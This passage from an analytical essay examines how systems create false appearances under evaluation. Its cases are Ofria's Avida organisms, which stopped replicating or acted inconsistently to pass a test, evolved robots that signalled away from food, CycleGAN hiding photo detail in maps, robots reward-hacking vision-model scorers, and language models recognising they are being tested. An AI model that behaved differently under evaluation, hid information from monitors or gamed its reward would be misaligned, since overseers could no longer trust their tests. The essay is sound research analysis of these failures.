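Lang and colleagues consider only what happens during the interaction, but *RLHS* (2025) points out that people may also mispredict its later consequences. A rater with a perfect view of a real grasp could still be wrong about whether the hand will drop the ball a minute later.

### No beliefs or aims on the system's side

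Filan questioned the definition of deceptive inflation itself. It compares a policy with the best possible one, which might happen to keep people unusually well informed, so a policy that merely told them less could count as deceptive. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered letting readers choose their own reference policy, but that the choice of reference changed the definition's meaning too much. He also believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference.

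Filan's other difficulty was that the verdict depends on how well the person forms beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes, bizarrely, that it has cleaned the whole house. Filan thought it might matter whether the robot knew she would think so. Emmons replied that the definition was deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". He was thinking of trial and error, where training would lead the robot to open the refrigerator if that earned it more approval, whether or not it could reason about anyone's beliefs.

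The definition is looser than that explanation suggests. Lang and colleagues adapted it from a verbal account by Peter Park and colleagues, in which a deceptive system induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the formal version, the false belief becomes a higher overestimation error, and the pursuit becomes a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. Both depend on how a policy's behaviour looks to a particular rater, and neither requires the system to have a belief or an aim, or its behaviour to come from training. The theorem does involve training, because it concerns the policy that training would select. A hand left switched off in front of the ball would get 0.8 from the invented rater, and by the definition alone it would count as deceptively inflating its performance.

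## The digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's digital organisms misled him without anyone misjudging a picture. An automatic test measured them accurately, but only in the test environment.

### Programs that copy themselves

The organisms lived in Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes each organism as a short program running on its own simulated processor. Its genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor in the paper's experiments had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program one instruction at a time and 35 did nothing.

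A finished copy went into one of the eight neighbouring cells on a grid, or into its parent's cell, and any program already there died. The grid held 3,600 programs, so a line of descent could grow only by displacing others. Copying was deliberately unreliable. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each copy had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At those rates, about one copy in five of a 50-instruction program is a mutant, or more than 700 in every 3,600 births.

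A program that runs more instructions finishes its copies sooner, so programs compete for processor time. Each program's share depends on its length and on a multiplier, which it can raise by doing logic tasks. Avida supplies numbers, each a string of 32 ones and zeros, and a program can read them, combine them and output a result. The multiplier goes up if the output is the right answer to one of nine tasks in all 32 positions. NOT flips every digit, so that 0110 becomes 1001, and doubles the multiplier. AND puts a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, and multiplies it by 4. EQU, the hardest task, puts a 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit, and multiplies it by 32.

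A program earns the bonus for each task only once in its lifetime, and the bonuses multiply. A program that does both NOT and AND therefore gets 2 × 4 = 8 times the processor time of an equally long program that does neither. If both need the same number of steps to make a copy, the first makes eight copies in the time the second makes one.

With rewards this large, populations tend to evolve the ability to do the tasks. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine tasks, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU from an ancestor that could do none of them. No population out of 50 evolved it when they rewarded only EQU, because nothing favoured the simpler tasks that the successful programs had built on.

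Programs in Avida can also evolve to run different instructions depending on which supplied numbers they read, so a number can act as a cue, a feature of the situation that a system responds to.

### Why Ofria wanted to hold speed constant

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can cope by copying themselves quickly or by withstanding mutations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast program makes ten copies in the time a slow one makes eight. If mutations ruin 60% of the fast program's copies and 25% of the slow one's, the fast program has four working offspring and the slow one has six.

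Caltech explains that a fast-replicating type sits on a high, narrow fitness peak, where a small change does great damage, so a slower type can win if mutations hurt it less on average. Ofria's colleagues called this effect "survival of the flattest". For *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) started two populations in Avida from each of 40 ancestors and gave one of each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. They confirmed that replication rates alone may not predict which type survives. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population's average fitness can rise even while its members replicate more slowly, provided they become robust enough to mutations.

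A population that does well at a high mutation rate may have become more robust, or it may have learned new tasks and begun to replicate faster. Ofria designed his test to rule out the second possibility. Avida paused at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a test environment, an isolated copy of the digital world. Only mutants that replicated no faster than their parents stayed in the population.

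The rule had an upper limit but no lower one, so a mutant that didn't replicate at all in the test passed. Ofria had good reasons for this. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or make no difference, and he wanted to see how populations withstood the harmful ones. Removing slow and sterile mutants would have removed much of what he was studying. A truly sterile mutant also wouldn't have spoiled the experiment, because it would have left no descendants.

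Another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. It capped the processor time that candidate programs could use but set no minimum. Some programs evolved to sleep forever, so they did no computing and never reached the cap.

### How fixed numbers became a cue

Replication rates in Ofria's population stayed level for a while, as he expected, but then began to climb. He eventually found that the organisms stopped replicating in response to the test's input numbers, which he had kept the same in every test, while inputs in the ordinary environment varied.

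Such a response barely reduces an organism's replication outside the tests. If the ordinary environment supplies random 32-bit numbers, any particular number comes up about once in 4.3 billion draws. An organism that halts only on the number used in the tests therefore halts in every test but almost never among its neighbours.

The response could have spread without any foresight. The following steps are a reconstruction, because nobody has published the actual sequence of mutations.

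Suppose a mutant gains only a useful task. It replicates faster in the test, and the system removes it. Every such mutant is removed this way, so replication speeds stay level. Suppose another mutant gains no task but happens to stop replicating when given the test's numbers. Its replication rate in the test is zero, so it passes. Back in the population it replicates at its parent's rate, with no selective advantage or disadvantage, and by luck it leaves some descendants. Later, one of these descendants gains the useful task. It also stalls in the test and passes, but in the population it replicates twice as fast as its neighbours. Its offspring take over the grid, and the stalling response spreads with the task because both are in the same genome.

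In Avida, a mutation that is useless or harmful when it arises can become valuable after a later mutation. Lenski and colleagues traced one population's route to performing the task EQU and found 111 steps, each with at least one new mutation. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler task and cut fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost the ability.

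The stalling response could have begun by matching only part of the test's number. A program that stalls whenever its first input ends in a binary 1 would pass the test if the test's number ended in 1, but it would also stall on half of all ordinary inputs. If it depended on the last three digits, it would stall by accident on only one input in eight. Each extra digit halves the number of accidental stalls, so selection could refine a crude response step by step.

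Ofria's test may also have protected the response once it had evolved. Lehman and colleagues don't specify where the system got the parent's replication rate. If it measured the parent in the test environment too, a parent that stalled there would have a recorded rate of zero. Any mutant that lost the response and replicated normally would count as faster than its parent, so the system would eliminate it.

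Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms evolved to "recognize" the inputs. The word is fair if it means only that those inputs reliably changed what the organisms did. That could happen in a program that compares an input with a stored pattern and then jumps past its copying instructions, or in one whose calculations go wrong on those particular numbers and never finish, and the published accounts fit both.

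### Random numbers and inconsistent organisms

Ofria next made the test's inputs random, with the same distribution as in the ordinary environment. That should have removed the cue, and a similar change had worked in another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. Because the objects always alternated between food and poison, a network could score well by treating each one as the opposite of the last. Randomising the order of the objects solved the problem.

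Ofria randomised the inputs, which helped but did not stop replication rates from rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. A program can do this without an internal source of randomness. If it performs a task only when its first input number ends in 1 in binary, random inputs will make it perform the task about half the time, both in the test and outside it.

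A simplified model shows why inconsistent behavior can be an advantage. In the model, a task doubles an organism's replication rate, and a mutant performs it half the time. The test eliminates the half of these mutants that perform the task while being tested, and the rest pass. In the ordinary environment, the survivors still perform the task half the time, so they replicate on average at 1.5 times the parental rate. The model starts with 100 organisms of the parental type, which double in number each generation, and 100 mutants.

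| Parental generations since the test | Parental line | Mutant line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 141 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,131 |

The mutant line doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of the parental line, so it catches up after two generations and stays ahead. Avida's grid is full, so the real lines would compete for a fixed number of cells, but the ratio between them would change in the same way. The test sets the mutants back only once, while their advantage compounds with every generation.

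Performing the task half the time isn't special. Let $p$ be the fraction of the time that the mutant performs it. A share $1-p$ of the mutants passes the test, and the survivors replicate at $1+p$ times the parental rate. They draw level with the parental line after

$$t = \frac{\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}}{p}$$

generations. For $p = 0.5$ this is 2. For $p = 0.9$ it is about 3.7, even though only one mutant in ten survives the test, and after about six generations that line is also ahead of the one that performs the task half the time. Only a mutant that performs the task every time can never get through. The robot hand's raters, in the invented example, favoured hovering over grasping because it produced the same picture so reliably, whereas Ofria's test was hardest on reliable organisms.

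The model leaves out further mutations, which would cause some of the survivors' offspring to be tested again. If one copy in five is a mutant, and half of those fail, the inconsistent line loses a tenth of its copies. By the same arithmetic, it would grow by a factor of about 2.6 per parental generation, against 2 for the parental line. But if every copy were a mutant, the factor would fall to about 1.8, and the inconsistent line would grow more slowly than the parental one. Ofria was interested in high mutation rates, but neither account gives the rate he used.

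With random inputs, the organisms no longer had to behave differently in the test. The test was misleading because it treated one sample of a variable behaviour as the organism's usual rate. Repeating the test with fixed inputs would only have produced the same result each time. With random inputs, ten independent tests would let through only one in 1,024 of the mutants that perform the task half the time, if the system removed any mutant that was fast even once. Even so, the descendants of a survivor would make up the loss in 20 generations. Averaging many tests before deciding would work better, since the average would approach 1.5 times the parental rate and reveal the mutant's faster replication.

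### Comparing organisms with their ancestors

Ofria solved the problem by measuring replication rates in the population itself instead of in a separate test. To hold replication speed constant, he tracked the rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Such a check uses no special inputs, so organisms can't evade it by responding to them. Behaving inconsistently doesn't help for long either. An organism that performs a useful task half the time might look ordinary at first, but it gains an advantage only by replicating faster, which the check detects. The only dependable way for an organism to stay in the population is to replicate no faster than its ancestors, which is what Ofria had wanted from the beginning.

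Comparing organisms with earlier ancestors as well as their parents probably helped too, though Lehman and colleagues don't explain this choice. Suppose the system can't detect gains of 1% or less. If it compared organisms only with their parents, each generation could be 1% faster than the last without being detected, and after a hundred generations the organisms would be 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Comparing them with a distant enough ancestor would reveal the accumulated gain long before that.

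The same weakness would have affected Ofria's earlier tests. Once a faster organism passed, the system judged that organism's mutants against it. If the system used the organism's true replication rate, the limit rose each time a faster organism passed.

Testing mutants in isolation had advantages over measuring the live population from the start. He could judge each mutant before it affected other organisms, and avoid the accidents of a crowded grid, where a program may die because a neighbour's copy lands in its cell. A fixed set of inputs also makes measurements easier to compare, and many experimenters would count it as good practice. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows about it. Their request seems reasonable here.

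### Two accounts by way of one researcher

Lehman and colleagues give the fuller account, and their 2020 version in the journal *Artificial Life* includes all three of Ofria's attempts. But the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005) had already described the story in a *Discover* article about Avida.

In both accounts, Ofria tested mutants, removed those that improved, and found that the organisms had evolved to respond to the numbers he used. The accounts differ on several other points.

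| | Zimmer, 2005 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofria's purpose | To see what happens if organisms can't adapt | To separate faster replication from robustness to mutations |
| Response to the test's numbers | Organisms stopped processing numbers | Organisms stopped replicating |
| Test with random inputs | Not mentioned | Rates kept rising as organisms performed tasks some of the time |
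| Successful fix | Not mentioned | Comparison with ancestors in the live population |

Some of this is probably due to limited space, since the episode takes up only two paragraphs near the end of Zimmer's article. It is there to illustrate how life evolves around attempts to control it. Ofria's remark that "Life will always find a way" suits that theme, and an account of the successful fix would have weakened it. A reader who knows only the 2005 version could easily conclude that Ofria never solved the problem.

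Zimmer's article is also the source of the wording that most humanizes the organisms. He writes that they had "tricked" Ofria, and he quotes Ofria's version of their reaction, "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" Ofria knew the programs thoroughly and is unlikely to have meant this literally. Lehman and colleagues are a little more careful. They put "playing dead" in quotation marks, add "in effect", and describe the test as "what amounted to a predator".

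Both accounts seem to come from Ofria, whom Zimmer quotes and who co-authored the later collection, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The accounts may differ because Zimmer condensed the story or because Ofria's memory and telling of it changed over thirteen years or more.

The collection is still a better source than the many summaries that now circulate. Lehman and colleagues assembled it by asking for anecdotes on the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes to present, and made the contributors co-authors. They call the result first-hand and fact-checked, and they wrote it partly because oral tradition is prone to error. But they also call it a "greatest hits" collection. Editors who choose about a third of the stories they receive will tend to pick the striking ones, so the collection is good evidence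 that such things happen but little evidence of how often.

Lehman and colleagues write that most of the unexpected results of this kind have never appeared in print. For Ofria's episode, they cite only the study by Wilke and colleagues on high mutation rates, published in *Nature* in 2001 (their 2020 reference list misprints the year as 2011). They cite it for the line of research Ofria was pursuing, and its abstract describes the 40 pairs of populations but doesn't mention a test that removes faster mutants. No publication seems to include the replication curves from the episode, the number of runs, or the genome of an organism that stopped replicating.

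The date of the episode is also uncertain. Zimmer wrote in May 2005 that it happened "not long ago", which fits a follow-up to the 2001 study somewhat better than the study itself.

It is a pity that the genome is missing, because Avida keeps unusually good records. Richard Lenski told Zimmer that the software automatically records every mutation in every organism. To study EQU, Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in a genome with a blank, one at a time, and found that 35 of the 60 were necessary for the task. The same procedure on one of Ofria's organisms could have shown which instructions made it stop replicating.

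### Hiding an ability and feigning death

The test result depends on whether a mutant stops processing numbers or stops replicating. Suppose a parent replicates at a rate of 1, and its mutant has gained the ability to perform a task that raises its rate to 2. If the mutant only stops processing numbers during the test, it loses the bonus but keeps copying itself, so the test records a rate of 1. If it stops replicating, the test records 0. Both results are accurate for the test environment, and the mutant passes either way.

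A rate of 1 suggests that the mutation made no difference, so the mutant looks like its parent and falsely appears to lack an ability. A rate of 0 suggests that the mutation was fatal, which is much further from the truth. This is closer to an animal feigning death than to a card player holding back a good card.

Organisms that stopped replicating in the test would have been easier to discover than those that only concealed a task. Ofria could have searched his records for organisms that had a rate of 0 in the test and thousands of descendants on the grid, which is impossible for a program that really can't replicate. An organism with a recorded rate of 1 and many descendants would have looked lucky, at least until its line spread too fast for luck to explain. Requiring a minimum rate in the test would also have caught the organisms that stopped replicating, but it would have removed the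 harmful mutations he wanted to keep and missed the organisms that only concealed a task.

The two behaviours may also need different changes to the program. A program that hides an ability has to skip the task and keep copying itself, while one that stops altogether may only need to fail. Tasks and copying can depend on the same instructions. In the first organism that could do EQU, Lenski and colleagues found three instructions that both EQU and replication required. A mutation that made a task go wrong on certain numbers could conceivably have stopped the copying as well, in which case Zimmer's wording and the later wording would describe the same organisms.

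Another possibility is that the 2005 article merged two stages of the story. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, organisms that faced fixed inputs stopped replicating, while those that faced random inputs sometimes skipped a task. An organism that passed the test by skipping a task was failing to show an ability it had, much as Zimmer describes. But it wasn't responding to the test, because it skipped the task just as often among its neighbours. Only Zimmer's account describes organisms that hid an ability only when tested, which is the behaviour closest to what people now worry about in AI models that behave differently under evaluation.

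## Experiments in which false appearances were measured

The published accounts of the robot hand and Ofria's organisms don't show whether either behaviour would return in a fresh run, or disappear if it no longer brought an advantage. Answering those questions requires repeated runs and a comparison group. Several published experiments have both, and the earliest used robots that signalled with coloured light.

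### Robots that shone away from the food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots that foraged in groups of ten. Their arena was three metres square and held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. For every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost a point if it was on the poison, over ten trials of a minute each. Every robot also had a ring that could shine blue, which the other robots could see. Shining it carried no penalty, and the colour had no built-in meaning.

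A robot that lit up at the food would help others find it, but it could lose its own place there, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. Floreano and colleagues varied who would bear this loss. They made each group from either ten genetically identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and they selected either the best 200 of 1,000 individuals or every member of the best 20 of 100 groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. For comparison, they ran all four again with the blue lights switched off.

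In three of the four combinations, robots with working lights scored higher than robots without them. With identical robots selected by group, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, the robots tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they also avoided blue light. Both conventions help the group, but signalling at the food earned more, about 260 points compared with 197.

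The exception was unrelated robots selected individually, which tended to light up when far from the food in all 20 runs. Surprisingly, the other robots still tended to approach the light in 17 of those runs. These groups scored significantly lower than the groups whose lights were off.

Floreano and colleagues offer what they call a potential explanation. Early on, the robots shone at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more blue light came from there and approaching blue light helped robots find food. A robot could then benefit from shining elsewhere, because this drew competitors away from the crowded food. Consistent with this explanation, robots forced to shine at random in a separate experiment also evolved to approach blue light. In the main experiment, the attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following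 the light had become less useful.

A network with 30 adjustable connections controlled each robot, linking ten inputs directly to three outputs. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third switched the light on or off. A robot's only memory was a trace of having touched food or poison, which faded within seconds. It is hard to see how such a simple system could represent what another robot believes.

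However, the robots misled other robots. The program that scored them always counted their time on the food correctly, so they did not fool their evaluator as the robot hand fooled its raters.

### Keeping quiet about the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) again evolved unrelated, individually selected robots, using 100 groups of ten over 500 generations in 20 independent lines. This time, the comparison robots' lights came on at random half the time, and this pattern could not evolve.

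They needed a measure of how much the light revealed. A robot's camera divides its surroundings into four quarters. Mitri and colleagues ranked the quarters by the amount of blue light in them, and recorded the share of the time $p_q$ that the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$. The index compares the uncertainty in those shares with the most uncertainty possible, which is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39:

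$$I = \frac{\ln 4 + \sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}$$

$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the brightest quarter. It would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, when the robots had started to crowd around the food and their lights made the crowd visible. It then fell steeply until generation 46. In every generation after the 22nd, it was significantly lower than in the comparison group, whose lights kept revealing the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up at the food, although 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time.

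The index never fell to zero, which surprised Mitri and colleagues. They argue that suppression weakens the selection that produces it. Once the light reveals little about where the food is, robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts less competition and loses fewer points. Mutations that turn the light back on then do little harm, and some persist.

A robot that goes dark at the food withholds a true signal, while one that shines elsewhere sends a false signal, provided that others treat blue light as a sign of food. The two can occur together. Withholding alone should leave the other robots searching as they would if none had lights, but a false signal can leave them worse off. Groups in the 2007 experiment scored lower than groups with no lights, which is good evidence that the lights misled robots.

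The 2009 experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It used random light as the comparison, so it shows that evolved robots revealed less than they would have by accident. The index doesn't show whether the light pointed towards the food or away from it, because it measures only how predictable the food's direction is. Food that always lay in the darkest quarter would also give an index of 1. But the robots kept a slight attraction to blue light until the end, so the light probably still pointed towards the food more often than away from it.

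National Geographic reported this result under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri and colleagues write mostly about concealing and suppressing information, which fits their data better.

### A photograph hidden in a map

A system can also hide information it has no reason to conceal. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style into another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without indicating which photograph matched which map.

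The method trains one network, $F$, to turn a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, to turn a map $y$ into a photograph. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes $F$ and $G$ to produce convincing results. But a convincing map could still be a map of the wrong place. Training therefore also reduces the cyclic consistency loss:

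$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert$$

Each term measures how much an image changes when it is converted into the other style and back. The designers hoped that $F$ would draw a building in the style of a map, and that $G$ would turn the drawing back into a photographic image of the building. Maps omit roof colours and most trees, so many different photographs fit the same map. If $G$ had only the map's ordinary content to work from, it would have to guess the missing details, and wrong guesses would raise the loss.

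Chu and colleagues noticed that $G$ accurately restored details that weren't visible in the map. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map that $F$ made from it looked plain grey in that spot, yet $G$ restored every dot. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, a fine texture appeared in the grey area.

To test whether $G$ relied on this texture, they added noise to the maps of 50 photographs before translating them back. Noise of 3 out of 256 brightness levels, too faint for a person to notice, changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. The missing detail was therefore in a faint pattern that changed over very short distances. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine variation, also destroyed the reconstruction.

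A map can hold a lot of data in such a pattern. Suppose it measures 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and each value can take any of four shades that look alike. Each value then carries two bits, so the whole map carries about 49,000 bytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

The code developed jointly in $F$ and $G$. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make $G$ produce a chosen photograph. Dharna and colleagues present this as collusion between networks. The comparison is partly reasonable, because both networks were trained to lower the same loss, but collusion usually also involves a victim.

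The discriminator that judged maps is the obvious candidate for having been deceived. It presumably kept the pattern faint, because visible black dots on a roof would have made the map easy to recognise as generated. But it only had to judge whether an image looked like a real map, and this one did. Similarly, most digital photographs contain a record of when they were taken, and not seeing the date doesn't mislead people who look at the picture.

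A researcher who saw the near-perfect reconstructions might still wrongly conclude that the networks had learned what buildings look like from above. But her opinion played no part in the training, whereas the raters' opinions determined the hand's reward. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three colours, where the networks could store the extra detail. If that worked, $G$ could restore the dots just as well from a channel that anyone could inspect. The networks needed to store the information somewhere, but training did not reward them for keeping it from the researcher.

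### Robots rewarded by a vision model

The resemblance to the robot hand is closer when another AI system replaces the raters. Researchers now often use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to assess whether a robot has followed an instruction.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and put it in place, with such a model's output as the only reward. The model often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. Across five training runs, the reward increased, but the arm never completed the task. Gumbsch and colleagues used three to ten demonstrations to find a wording of the instruction that produced fewer false positives, and policies trained with that wording learned more.

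*RoboReward* (2026) describes a mistake that looks even more like the one the raters made. A robot was told to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. In the last frame it held the monkey above the towel and had not clearly put it down, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it five points out of five. This was an error about a single recording, and it doesn't show that training would favour holding toys over towels.

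The most thorough measurements come from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, and trained its policy on scores from Robometer, a vision model that estimates from eight frames whether the robot has succeeded. In a control condition, they gave the same policy the same amount of training but based its reward on the simulator's record of the middle drawer. They ran each condition five times and tested every resulting policy on the same 512 starting situations.

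| | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| After training on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| After training on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer's scores made the robot better at the task, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points compared with the control. Luo and colleagues then ran policies from both conditions on a physical robot, with 120 attempts each. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the control policies in 10.0%, and those trained on Robometer's scores in 24.2%.

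Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because in most of them the robot achieved very little. Both outcomes scored above that average, so by the rule in the replicator equation both should grow. Luo and colleagues use a version of this rule for training that also penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point:

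$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{r/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an attempt, $r$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. For a rough check, we can assume that every attempt of a given type gets the average score for that type, which is 0.18 for the remaining failures. With $\beta = 0.5$, successes would then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, not far from the measured 27% and 25%.

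A common safeguard did not reveal the problem. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy cases in which the robot had hardly moved anything. When the robot had used the wrong drawer in the failure, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The hand's raters needed a better view, but nothing blocked the camera's view of the drawers in these robot recordings. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could label wrong-drawer failures by watching the videos. Robometer failed to connect what the videos showed with the instruction. When Luo and colleagues rescored the recordings with an instruction that named the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

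### Language models that recognise a test

Like Ofria's organisms, modern language models may respond to signs of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a response inside six models whose internals are publicly available. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between paired prompts to find a direction from "test" to "real use".

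They then measured where other prompts fell along that direction, using 100 messages from real conversations and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark in each test. At each model's best layer, the benchmark question scored as more test-like than the real message in over 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some other layers did worse than guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary messages in topic and style, which may explain part of the separation.

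The models seldom mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each and had another language model look for such mentions. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. A prompt's position along the internal direction barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test, but adding that direction to a model's activity made such mentions more common in the models they tried.

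Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews some of it. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added remarks about testing to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) link spontaneous remarks of this kind with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

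The type of test may matter as well. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sorted one model's responses by whether its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability or of safety, and found that the model complied more readily when it thought its ability was being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had said too often that it was being tested.

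The organisms and the language models may have acquired their responses differently. Stalling during the test helped Ofria's organisms stay in the population. In the two models whose training stages Heidari and colleagues could examine, the internal difference between tests and ordinary use existed before any training in how to answer people. Models can apparently learn to tell the two apart from reading text, without any reward for passing. If a model then refuses more requests during a test, the test exaggerates its caution, but this does not show that training favoured the refusals *because* they impressed an evaluator. Showing that would require changing what the evaluator rewards and retraining the model.

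### Running it again with a different payoff

In another task, Luo and colleagues instructed their robot to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Before training, the researchers predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy if it looked similar to the red cube and started in that position, but not in two other arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

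They also removed the reward for moving the wrong object and changed nothing else. After each attempt, they copied the simulated scene, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and had Robometer score pictures of the copy. A robot that had opened the upper drawer now got no credit, because the pictures showed that drawer in its original position. Wrong-drawer failures stayed near their starting level, at 16%. In the arrangement where the decoy had been a serious problem, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Making new pictures of the scene without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the changed reward.

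The light-signalling robots responded to their payoff in the same way. Their bodies and arena were the same in all four combinations, and robots that shared their genes or were selected as a group evolved useful signals. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the more general point that a swarm does better at its designer's objective the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's.

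All 20 runs with unrelated, individually selected robots ended with the robots emitting light away from the food, so that outcome was not an accident of one population's history. The identical robots selected by group were also scored the same way in every run, but their signals varied. Some runs settled on signalling at the food and others at the poison, so someone who saw only one run might have thought its convention was inevitable.

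OpenAI's white lines also changed what was rewarded, but without counts of the hovering before and after they were added, or a comparison hand that kept training without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the hovering they removed.

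## Whether deception requires intention

Philosophers disagree about what deception requires. Many say it requires an intention and a belief, and it is hard to see how a program of 50 instructions could have either. Fuller records of the robot hand and the digital organisms might show how much each false appearance depended on the advantage it brought, but they would not settle whether to call it deception.

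### The traditional definition, clause by clause

The dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is too broad. By this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives everyone who sees it. A person also deceives someone if she tells him there is no philosophy talk on Friday because she mistakenly believes it, or if she mentions a talk on Lewis and the Christians, meaning David Lewis, and he thinks she means C. S. Lewis.

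The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes the light and the misunderstanding about Lewis. Steffi's mistake about Friday doesn't count either, because she believes what she tells Paul. Someone must also end up with a false belief, so a person whose trick convinces nobody has only tried to deceive. Philosophers who accept this definition can still say Steffi misled Paul, because they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Others, such as Chisholm and Feehan, think people can deceive unintentionally.

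The hand meets part of the definition of deception, because raters falsely believed it was grasping the object when it was only hovering. A stricter version also requires the deceiver to produce the evidence for the false belief, so a surgeon who implanted a belief in vampires by operating on someone's brain would not count as a deceiver. The hand meets this requirement too, since the raters judged by its position on the screen. But nothing OpenAI published shows that the policy had a belief about whether it was holding the object, or an intention concerning the raters.

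Some philosophers relax the requirement about belief. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He seems to have deceived her, so Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver *not believe* what he gets the other person to believe. Anything without beliefs meets this condition automatically. Whether the robot hand deceived anyone would then depend entirely on whether it intended to.

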